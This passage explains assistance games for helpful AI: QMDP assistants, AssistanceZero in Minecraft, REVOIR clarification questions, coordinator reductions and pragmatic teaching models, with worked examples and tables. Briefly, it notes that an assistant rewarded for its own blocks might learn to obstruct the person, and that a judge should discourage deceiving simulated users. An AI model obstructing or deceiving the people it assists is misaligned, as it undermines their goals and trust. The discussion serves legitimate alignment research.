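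Fern and colleagues expect this weakness to matter little in many tasks, because a user's actions soon reveal her goal. They prove a guarantee for a restricted case in which the assistant offers a helpful action before each of the user's steps. She accepts the action whenever it suits her goal, and can decline an unsuitable one without penalty. The assistant tracks which goals are consistent with everything she has done, and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their prior probabilities.

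Each rejected offer removes at least half of the probability on the list. If the offered action suited goals with half or more of that probability, the rejection rules those goals out. If it suited less than half, the action she took instead suits no more than that, and only the goals it suits stay on the list. The expected number of rejected offers is therefore at most the entropy of the prior in bits. With eight equally likely goals, this limit is three, however long the task. The assistant does no planning to gain information, because its mistakes carry no penalty and it learns a lot from each one. The game with goals A and B is difficult because a mistake there carries a high penalty and can't be undone.

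Without these restrictions, the general problem is PSPACE-complete even if the world is deterministic, so no known efficient method solves every case. The proof relies on users whose actions reveal almost nothing about their goals until it is too late to help, and Fern and colleagues consider such users unrealistic.

Twelve computer science students played two games to test the method. In the first, a player crossed a grid to fetch an object and had to open a door before each move, while the assistant tried to open the right door for her. Two versions of the assistant saved 51% and 55% of the actions that an optimal player would have needed alone. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the second game, players cooked one of eight dishes, and the savings were 54% and 64%.

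The better version in the kitchen replaced part of QMDP with the more pessimistic assumption that the assistant would help once and then leave the user to finish alone. This version helped earlier, while the other waited until it was nearly sure of the dish. This fits the table above, because an assistant that expects to know everything at the next step has little reason to help now.

Fern and colleagues also added a search that sampled possible futures up to three steps ahead. With simulated players, the search raised the savings in the door game from 54% to 62%, but it also increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. It made no significant difference in the kitchen game. Looking ahead should help most when the assistant can ask questions, which neither game allowed.

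In a third test, the assistant suggested folders to a simulated user who wanted to open or save a file, and revised its suggestions when she ignored them. With 810 recorded requests and 226 folders, she needed an average of 1.23 clicks, compared with 1.37 with an existing predictor. Part of the gain came from considering folders that the user had never opened.

QMDP is still used. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) infers a person's goal from both her instructions and her actions, then chooses its own action using the same kind of average.

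### AssistanceZero: ten to the power of 400 goals

All of Fern and colleagues' methods need a list of goals, and computing a value for each becomes impossible when the list is long. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work on assistance games had considered fewer than 20 goals. Their game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each position holds one of ten block types, counting air. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 if the structure gets a step closer to the plan and −1 if it gets a step further away.

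If the assistant ignores what it might learn later, it should place a block only when it is more than 50% sure that the block belongs there. Digging out the foundation requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot. Mistakes can be undone, which makes this game more forgiving than the one with goals A and B.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error without planning ahead. Most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for blocks it placed itself helped a little, but this changes the game being played, and they warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Even with this change and an extra training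 signal for correct blocks, the best PPO assistant built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can simulate a move because it knows the rules and can see the whole board. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network with four outputs, all computed from the history of the game:

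- a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house;
- a probability for each action the person might take next.

The network's third output serves as the belief. It gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, rather than one probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The network learns to produce these probabilities from games in which the finished house is known, and does not apply Bayes' rule to a list of houses.

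Before each move, the search simulates many possible continuations. It picks an action for the assistant that looks promising or that it has seldom tried, draws the person's reply from the predicted actions, and works out the new state of the grid. It averages the step's reward over the predicted houses. When the search reaches a new situation, the network makes new predictions from the history so far, including the simulated reply. The search then passes the estimated value back up the tree to all the actions that led there. Because the predictions change with each simulated reply, AssistanceZero plans over future beliefs, as the planning robot does. After each round of games, training adjusts the network so that its first output moves towards the choices the search made and the other three move towards what actually happened.

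With the same simulated person that Laidlaw and colleagues used to test PPO, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. Together they completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% when the simulated person worked alone. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so the network had already learned what the search could add. The assistant did need memory of the game, because in a separate test an assistant without memory layers didn't help at all.

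### Where the model of the person came from

The simulated person also had to resemble real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of these, an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. They built eight models of the person using the recordings and reinforcement learning, and compared them with real players. The table gives four of them. Prediction error is cross-entropy on the actions of people who built alone, and lower is better.

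| Model of the person | Prediction error | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal builder trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal builder trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with tree search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The near-optimal builders work too fast and in ways people don't. The pure imitator predicts single actions well, but its small errors add up and it falls behind. A method called piKL combines the two by searching for rewarding actions while staying close to what the imitator would do. It predicts nearly as well as the imitator and builds at roughly human speed, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant.

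The model of the person stays fixed once the assistant's training begins. AssistanceZero therefore looks for a best response to that model, but nothing in the procedure makes the person's policy a best response to the assistant. In the simplified kitchen, the same method would reach the better equilibrium only if the model came from people who already set out tomatoes as a signal, because finding that equilibrium from greedy behaviour requires choosing both policies together. Some of the recorded players may well have adapted their building to the human helper, and the model would have learned this, but none of them had played with the trained assistant.

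### The assistant with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with two others, modelled on the ways companies train language models. The pretrained assistant learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict the person's next action without seeing the plan, and acted only when it was confident, much like an autocomplete tool for programmers. The fine-tuned assistant started from the same network and then learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recordings. With the piKL model as the person, the results were:

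| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

This test favours AssistanceZero because it had trained with the same model that played the person. A study with 16 people is a better check. Each participant built the same house five times. The first time was for practice, and the other four, in varying order, were alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The houses had not appeared in training, and the participants did not know which assistant they were working with.

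Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). AssistanceZero also showed several behaviours that nobody had programmed. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Such a correction takes the person very little effort and gives the assistant a lot of information, and participants singled out this behaviour for praise.

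The study shows that a best response to a good model can help people who were not in the model's training data. It is weaker evidence that assistance games work better than the usual way of training language models. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that usually follows fine-tuning. They explain that RLHF compares single responses, and that it is hard to judge whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up.

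### Language-model assistants

When the robot is a language model, the hidden θ is what the user means by an ambiguous request, and the model must choose whether to answer or ask a question first. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train such an assistant. Messages are the actions, a second language model plays a user with a given task, and a third judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. They expect this to encourage questions, because the reward covers the whole conversation. It should also discourage deception, because fooling the simulated user would not fool the judge.

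*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach without training. Its method, REVOIR, fixes a model of the user and approximates the solution of the resulting POMDP while the assistant is running. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation, and these scored guesses form the belief. For a possible question, REVOIR simulates the answer under each guess, updates the scores and estimates the value of the assistant's next action. It asks the question only if this value, minus the burden of the question and answer on the user, is higher than the value of acting now.

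In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while an assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. General-purpose reasoning models did worse, and asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. All the users were simulated, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a different model of the user from the one used to test it. REVOIR assumes that it will act right after the answer, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only together with a second one, like the weak hints at q = 0.6.

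When users could correct a wrong answer cheaply, REVOIR often found that asking first had no advantage. The game with goals A and B shows why. Suppose that a wrong action costs only 0.1, and that the person then corrects the robot, which does the right thing a step later. Acting at once is now worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.92

which is slightly more than the 0.9 from waiting for a person who is sure to reveal her goal.

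Other researchers train assistants by reinforcement learning against a simulated user. This setup has the same structure as an assistance game, even if they don't call it one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the most common simulator as a language model told to play a user with a particular intent and to avoid giving too much detail. More realistic variants begin with a message from a real user or add a trait such as impatience. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains versions of a small language model in turn-by-turn conversations with several simulated users. Every version improved on the original model in a test with 1,024 tasks, but the versions trained with the paper's own specially trained simulators met the most requirements on average.

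## The best joint policy and how it is computed

The assistants in the previous section looked for a best response to a given human policy, which does not always lead to the best pair of policies. In the simplified kitchen, where the person sets out either bread at no penalty or a tomato at a penalty of 0.3, the best response to a greedy person yields 0.60, while the joint optimum yields 0.88. Both players have to change their policies together to reach that optimum.

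### An agreement made before she knows her wish

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute a joint optimum in which the players coordinate before the person learns θ. If they coordinated afterwards, she could tell the robot what she wants. Beforehand, they can only agree on what each will do in every case, including what she will do for values of θ that turn out not to be hers.

The timing also matters because a person who already knows her wish might prefer a different agreement. The robot in the simplified kitchen has four policies, one for each way of responding to bread and to a tomato. The table shows the pair's reward under each policy if the person knows the policy and acts as well as she can for each wish.

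| Robot's reply to bread | Robot's reply to a tomato | Reward if she wants a sandwich | Reward if she wants soup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | Sandwich | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| Sandwich | Soup | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Soup | Sandwich | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Soup | Soup | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The joint optimum is the best agreement on average, but another agreement can be better for some wishes. Someone who knew she wanted soup would choose the third row, where bread means soup and she saves the effort of the tomato. Before she knows what she wants, the second row is better, because she is more likely to want a sandwich and it makes sense to use the easier signal for the more likely wish.

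One way to search for the best joint policy is to fix the robot's policy and find the person's best response, then fix that and find the robot's best response, and so on. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, call this the person-by-person approach. It stops when neither player can improve alone, and they point out that the result is in general not the best pair of policies. In the office-supply game, one round leads from greedy play to the optimal equilibrium. In the simplified kitchen, the method stays at greedy play, which is already an equilibrium.

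### An imagined coordinator

Nayyar and colleagues offer a way around this problem for teams whose members share some of their information. They imagine a coordinator that sees only what all the members see. Because it lacks their private information, the coordinator gives each member a rule, called a prescription, rather than choosing the action directly. The prescription turns that member's private information into an action.

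Their smallest example has two members. Each sees one shared bit and one private bit, and then chooses a bit. A member's strategy must cover four possible observations, so each member has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, which makes 256 pairs. The coordinator sees the shared bit first and, for each of the bit's two values, compares only 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions, for a total of 32.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this idea to the assistance game. Each step then works as follows:

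1. The coordinator looks at the state of the world, s, and its belief about θ, b.
2. It chooses a rule δ for the person, which assigns an action to every possible wish, and an action aᴿ for the robot. The robot has no private information, so it doesn't need a rule.
3. The person looks up her own θ in the rule and does what it prescribes, while the robot carries out its action.
4. The coordinator sees what she did and updates its belief, ruling out every wish for which δ prescribed something else.
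5. The world moves to its next state, and the coordinator starts again.

In the full cooking game, for example, the coordinator might tell the robot to prepare bread, and tell the person to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. If she then prepares tomatoes, the coordinator knows she wants soup.

The coordinator's problem is a POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), each of its actions is a pair (δ, aᴿ), and its observation is what the person did. The best value it can achieve satisfies

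V(s, b) = max over δ and aᴿ of E[ R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γ V(s′, b′) ]

where the average runs over θ, drawn from the belief b, and over the next state.

Solving this POMDP also solves the original problem, because every pair of policies corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected reward, and vice versa. The players don't need a real coordinator. They both know everything it would know, so each can work out which rule it would have chosen and follow that rule.

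The players then need to remember only the state of the world and the belief, because in any POMDP the belief about the hidden state contains everything from the past that matters for later decisions. Here s is visible, so only the belief about θ needs updating. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot chooses actions using only s and its belief, and the person uses these and θ.

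### Why other team problems are harder

The reduction helps so much because θ is the only private information and never changes. In a general decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), each player may receive a new private observation at every step, so the coordinator must consider everything each player might have seen so far. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the number of possible observation sequences for one player is the number of possible observations raised to the power of the number of steps. Four observations and ten steps give more than a million sequences, and the player's rule needs an entry for each. By contrast, a person with six possible wishes needs a rule with only six entries, however long the game lasts.

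Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, prove how hard the general problem is by turning a puzzle into a game for two players. The puzzle is to cover a floor with several types of tile, following rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the game, each player learns one random position on the floor and must name a type of tile for it without knowing the other player's position. They lose a point if their answers break a rule, or if they have the same position and name different types. They can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole floor. Anyone who can find the best joint policy can therefore tell whether a valid tiling exists. A floor with more than a million positions needs a game of only about 40 steps, so a short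 description of a game can represent a very large puzzle.

Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, even with two players, so no algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, whereas exact methods for an ordinary POMDP take exponential time. If n is 6, for instance, the exponential 2ⁿ is 64, while the doubly exponential 2^(2ⁿ) is about 2 × 10¹⁹.

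An assistance game would lose some of its advantage if the person kept noticing things the robot couldn't see, such as what was left in the fridge. Her rule would then have to cover these observations as well as her wish.

### The cost that remains

The coordinator has few hidden states to consider but a great many actions. There are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| possible rules for the person, and the coordinator can combine each of them with any of the robot's actions, which gives

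|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

actions in total. If each player has 4 actions and θ has 6 possible values, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 rules and 16,384 actions. A seventh wish would raise this to 65,536.

The number of possible plans grows rapidly with each step planned ahead. Value iteration, the standard exact method, starts at the end of the game and builds longer plans out of shorter ones. A two-step plan contains an action for now and a next action for each of the four things the person might do. With 16,384 actions to choose from, that makes 16,384⁵, or about 10²¹, two-step plans before the method discards any. If the planner had to choose only the robot's actions, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024.

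### Working out her best action directly

Malik and colleagues reduce the problem to this smaller size by using the fact that the person knows θ. If she also knows how the robot will respond to each of her actions, she can work out which action is best for her. The planner can do the same calculation for each possible value of θ, so it doesn't need to try every rule.

Suppose the robot follows a plan σ. The plan consists of an action aᴿ for now and, for each action a that the person might take, a further plan v(a). Write W(σ; s, θ) for the reward the pair can expect from state s if the robot follows σ and her wish is θ. Since the planner works backwards, it already knows W for the shorter plans. The future value of her action a is therefore

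Q(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, aᴿ) W(v(a); s′, θ)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. A perfectly rational person chooses the action with the highest Q, so the value of the longer plan is

W(σ; s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max over a of Q(a)

This is the modified Bellman update. A Bellman update computes the value of a decision from the values of the situations it can lead to. In the standard version, the planner also has to try each rule δ, a search that the modified version replaces with the maximum over a.

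The result is still optimal because the coordinator averages over wishes, and each entry of the rule affects only one term of the average. If Q(a, θ) is the value of action a for a person with wish θ, then

max over δ of Σ b(θ) Q(δ(θ), θ) = Σ b(θ) max over a of Q(a, θ)

With six wishes and four actions, the left side compares 4,096 rules, while the right side needs only 24 values of Q.

The entries of her rule affect each other only through the robot's responses, which the plan σ has already fixed. For example, if she also begins with bread when she wants soup, then bread is weaker evidence for a sandwich, but this doesn't change how the robot responds under σ. The planner still accounts for what her actions tell the robot, because it considers every plan for the robot and works out how she would act under each one. The table for the simplified kitchen shows this calculation. It has four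 rows, one for each of the robot's policies, although there are 16 pairs of policies.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the same idea in their game of many rounds, searching only through the robot's policies and pairing each with the person's best response. For one round with ten possible wishes and ten actions for each player, this reduces the search from 10²⁰ pairs of policies to 10¹⁰ robot policies. The number is still large because each robot policy must include a reply to each of the person's ten actions.

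### A person who makes mistakes

Because the update computes the value of each of her actions, it also works for a person who doesn't always choose the best one. The planner needs only a rule that gives the probability of each action from these values. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the update becomes

W(σ; s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ Σ π(a) Q(a), with π(a) proportional to exp(βQ(a))

Unlike the noisy person in standard IRL, this person takes the robot's response into account when valuing her actions, so she still teaches the robot, although unreliably.

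In the simplified kitchen with β = 3, the robot's four policies earn 0.51, 0.83, 0.76 and 0.31, in the order of the table. Answering a tomato with soup is still the best policy, though it earns a little less than with a perfect teacher. At β = 0 she acts at random, so the robot learns nothing from her choice. Always making a sandwich is then the best policy and earns 0.45, compared with 0.35 for a robot that treats her choice as a signal.

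Malik and colleagues prove that the method finds the optimum for a perfectly rational person, but their proof doesn't cover a person who chooses noisily. Suppose she has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and β is 3. She earns 0.95 on average. If the robot finds a better way to handle her mistake, so that the worse action is worth 0.3, her average falls to 0.92 because she makes the mistake more often. A robot can therefore do better overall by responding less well to a mistake. Value iteration normally discards plans that are not the best for any belief, so it might discard the one needed here.

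### How much faster the new update is

Malik and colleagues compared the two updates on versions of the cooking game. The table gives their times for exact value iteration with two ingredients, so each player has three actions (either ingredient or nothing). The second column follows from the formula above.

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
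| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

On a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster with three recipes. Malik and colleagues prove that it reduces the work in a single step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, which is 27 in this case. The saving over the whole calculation is much larger because each step builds on the plans from the previous one.

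Adding ingredients slows the computation more than adding recipes does. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish in two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Each new ingredient gives both players another action, so the robot has more actions to choose from and more of the person's actions to respond to.

For larger games, Malik and colleagues adapted approximate methods. One of these, POMCP, simulates many possible games and gradually concentrates on the actions that have done well. Their version keeps a running estimate of the value of each of the person's actions for each wish, and uses these estimates to choose her actions in the simulations. With four recipes, four ingredients and 30,000 simulations, it earned an average of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP and 0.51 for a variant designed for teams whose members see each other's actions. The results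 varied a lot (the reported spreads are between 0.12 and 0.22), but the order is what one would expect. At the start of this game, the adapted version has five actions to choose from and ordinary POMCP has 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125, so 30,000 simulations let ordinary POMCP try each action fewer than ten times on average.

A second test used a Mars rover on a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks. A scientist who knows which rocks are valuable steers the rover for part of the day, and it drives itself for the rest. The standard methods ran out of memory when the rover could take more than one step in its own turn. The adapted method took at most two hours to find the optimal policy when the scientist and the rover had two steps each.

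### Why she waits when she wants a sandwich

Malik and colleagues used the faster method to study optimal play in the original cooking game, where a sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. At the joint optimum, the robot begins with meat, while the person prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot expects her to prepare tomatoes for soup, so it can infer from her inaction that she wants a sandwich.

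Malik and colleagues compared this solution with IRL, in which a greedy person picks at random among the ingredients that would be equally good if she were cooking alone. The robot knows this and plans its best response. She may begin with any of the three ingredients if she wants soup, and with meat or bread if she wants a sandwich. Starting with tomatoes therefore shows that she wants soup, but starting with bread raises the probability the robot assigns to a sandwich only from 50% to 60%. In versions with different numbers of recipes, the greedy person and the robot failed to make the right dish up to half the time, while the optimal pair always succeeded.

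Malik and colleagues call her waiting pure signalling. It is a real signal, but with only these two recipes the robot doesn't need it. Both dishes contain one unit of meat and one of bread, so the robot can prepare meat and then bread without watching the person, and leave the rest to her. She adds either the second unit of bread or the two units of tomatoes, and the dish is always right. The greedy person's trouble in this version comes at least partly from ignoring what the robot is about to do. She may, for instance, prepare meat when the robot does.

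A third dish can make the signal necessary. Suppose that she might also want a stew with one unit of meat and three of tomatoes, that the game lasts two rounds, and that any extra unit spoils a dish. No fixed pair of actions by the robot now works for all three dishes, but the following plan does.

| Her wish | First round: robot | First round: person | Second round: robot | Second round: person |
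|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | Meat | Nothing | Bread | Bread |
| Soup | Meat | Tomatoes | Tomatoes | Bread |
| Stew | Meat | Tomatoes | Tomatoes | Tomatoes |

The robot's second action depends on what the person did first. If she wants soup, but the robot would take starting with bread as a sign that she wants a sandwich, she has to start with something else, even though soup contains bread. Her first action doesn't have to show whether she wants soup or stew, because the robot's next action is the same for both.

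### What six recipes leave open

The coordinator is useful for calculation, but it assumes that somebody can program both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly infeasible, though they suggest that the solution might help to train people as teachers. In the comparison with IRL, both players in the optimal pair were programs with matching policies. A real person has no such program, and several programs may be equally good. In the game with three dishes, for example, a person who wants a sandwich could begin with bread instead of nothing and leave the last unit of bread to the robot.

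The method is also hard to scale. It no longer has to search through every rule for the person, but like the methods of Fern and colleagues, it still computes a value for each possible wish, so it couldn't handle the Minecraft game. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the earlier assistance games as small grid worlds with unrealistic goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. The number of plans for the robot still grows exponentially with the number of actions the person has. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 63% of the best joint reward in every game. Malik and colleagues say they are far from solving the problem in the continuous, high-dimensional real world.

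We also can't tell from the cooking results how much joint planning would help in a larger task. Joint planning gained 0.4% over greedy play in the office-supply game, but in some versions of the cooking game the optimal pair succeeded about twice as often as the greedy pair. In the cooking game, the person has very few chances to show what she wants, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the meal. Someone building a house in Minecraft takes hundreds of actions and can undo mistakes, so she may reveal most of what the assistant needs to know without trying to teach it.

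## Teaching through actions, and reading actions as teaching

Nobody can program a person to play her part of a joint optimum, so a designer needs another reason to expect that the person will teach and that the robot will interpret her actions correctly. One approach starts from greedy play and has each player reason about the other, one step at a time.

### Four levels of reasoning

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* illustrates the steps with a person who shows a robot how to reach a goal. The robot knows it may use the pavement, but not whether it may walk on the grass. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to the grass being allowed, and that the grass and pavement routes are equally good for the person if it is.

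A greedy person then takes either route with probability 1/2. If the grass is forbidden, she takes the pavement. A literal robot assumes that she behaves like this, so when it sees her on the pavement, its belief that the grass is allowed falls to

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

A person who is teaching anticipates how the literal robot will interpret her actions. In a simple model, her probability of choosing a route is proportional to how strongly the robot would believe the truth after seeing her take it. If the grass is allowed, walking on it would raise that belief to 1, while walking on the pavement would leave it at 1/3, so she takes the grass with probability 3/4. A pragmatic robot assumes that she teaches this way. When it sees her on the pavement, its belief that the grass is allowed falls to 1/5, because a teacher who could have used the grass probably would have.

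In most assistance games, the robot must act as well as infer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write the four levels for a game in which the person moves first and the robot replies. Their greedy person is Boltzmann-rational:

π₀(a | θ) ∝ exp( βᴴ Q₀(a; θ) )

Here Q₀ is the value of action a if she works alone, βᴴ measures how rational she is, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The literal robot updates its prior b on this assumption, then chooses its reply aᴿ:

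b₁(θ | a) ∝ π₀(a | θ) b(θ)

π₁(aᴿ | a) ∝ exp( βᴿ Σ b₁(θ | a) Q(a, aᴿ; θ) )

The sum runs over the possible goals, and βᴿ is the robot's own rationality parameter. Q is the reward for the two actions plus the most the pair could earn afterwards if the robot knew θ, which is the same optimistic assumption as in QMDP. The teaching person values each action by the replies she expects from the literal robot:

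Q₂(a; θ) = Σ π₁(aᴿ | a) Q(a, aᴿ; θ)

π₂(a | θ) ∝ exp( βᴴ Q₂(a; θ) )

Finally, the pragmatic robot updates its prior on the assumption that she teaches, and takes the action with the highest expected value:

b₃(θ | a) ∝ π₂(a | θ) b(θ)

### Where the reasoning settles

A person who anticipated the pragmatic robot would in turn take the grass with probability 5/6 when it is allowed. A robot that expected this would lower its belief that the grass is allowed to 1/7 after seeing her on the pavement. Further rounds of this reasoning lower that belief to 1/9, 1/11 and so on. In the limit, she uses the pavement only when the grass is forbidden, and the robot treats her doing so as proof that it is. Another round would change nothing, so her way of teaching and the robot's way of interpreting her have reached a fixed point.

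Psychologists developed this idea to explain how people teach each other. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who knows a concept h and chooses an example d to help a learner find it:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

The number α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples. Shafto and colleagues use α = 1, as the grass example does. Each equation depends on the other, so a solution is a teacher's strategy and a learner's strategy that together satisfy both. There are usually several solutions, and the starting assumption about the teacher determines which one the iteration reaches. The theory describes the result of the reasoning, and people may reach it without working through the levels in their heads.

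Shafto and colleagues tested the model by having 73 students play a game about a rectangle on a board. Teachers saw the rectangle and marked points inside or outside it to help someone else guess where it was. The model predicts that teachers will put inside points in opposite corners and outside points close to the rectangle's edge. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points were in corners, and 97% of the outside points were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle. Learners who heard that a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with those points in the corners. None of the students had a real partner, so they had no chance to settle on a convention.

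### From teaching to helping

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) brings this fixed point into assistance games. It assumes a person whose choices are noisy and relies on the human habit of teaching, instead of assuming two perfectly rational players who agree on everything beforehand. The person aims for a high shared reward, whereas the teacher in the psychological model wants only that the learner believe the truth.

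In their version, the person sees the robot's action before she chooses her own, because people can usually tell what a robot is about to do from the beginning of its movement. Her policy and the robot's new belief b′ are

π(a | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp( β Q(s, b, aᴿ, a; θ) )

b′(θ) ∝ π(a | s, b, aᴿ; θ) b(θ)

This Q is the expected reward over the rest of the game, including everything that follows from b′. The value of her action therefore depends on what the robot will infer from it, and what the robot infers depends on how likely she is to choose that action for each goal. The solution is a fixed point, where the robot's inferences and her choice probabilities are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game and solve for such a fixed point at each step. The robot takes the action with the highest expected Q, so its planning also takes its future beliefs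 into account. She can't see the robot's belief, but Fisac and colleagues assume that she can estimate it and treat her errors as part of the noise in her choices.

Their example is set in another kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The person wants soup, but the robot starts out strongly believing that she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. The pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because a teacher who wanted salad would have added spinach. The literal robot assumes that she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out that she wants soup. It presumably learns little from her waiting, because a person who wanted salad could have left the spinach to a robot that knew the recipe. She acts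 the same way with both robots, so the pair with the pragmatic robot succeeds only because that robot interprets her actions differently.

Fisac and colleagues also solved games with four recipes, where the robot starts with no preference among the recipes. The table gives the probability that the pair cooks the right dish.

| Person's rationality | Greedy person and literal robot | Teaching person and pragmatic robot |
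|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

When the person is very noisy, neither pair does much better than a one-in-four guess. From β = 2.5 upwards, the second pair succeeds far more often than the first, and at β = 5 it succeeds more than twice as often. The comparison changes both players at once, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the person's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation. Both people were simulated, and each robot had the right model of its partner.

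The computation is still PSPACE-complete in general, like solving a POMDP. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac look for games in which the four levels are enough and the robot no longer needs to plan over its future beliefs.

### The ceiling on what a literal robot can infer

Their example is a game in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. She doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces. She places the first block, which tells the robot nothing because both shapes need it, and the robot puts the second on top. She then places the third block and the robot the fourth. The wide shape needs both of these beside the tower, while the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1, which gives these rewards:

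| Her block, then the robot's | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the person wants the wide shape, and the robot gives that shape a probability of 0.25. A greedy person who wants the wide shape has one best action, the side. A greedy person who wants the tall shape could place either block first, so the side is also one of her two best actions.

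How far can it raise the robot's belief in the wide shape? Let k be the number of best actions for the true goal and m the number for the rival goal. Let b and b′ be the robot's prior probabilities for the true goal and the rival. As βᴴ grows, a greedy person comes to choose evenly among her best actions. She then takes a shared best action with probability 1/k if she has the true goal and 1/m if she has the rival goal. Bayes' rule gives

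(b/k) / (b/k + b′/m) = m·b / (m·b + k·b′)

With k = 1, m = 2, b = 0.25 and b′ = 0.75, this limit is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it an inference ceiling. A literal robot that expects a less rational person learns less from the side, so its belief stays below 0.4.

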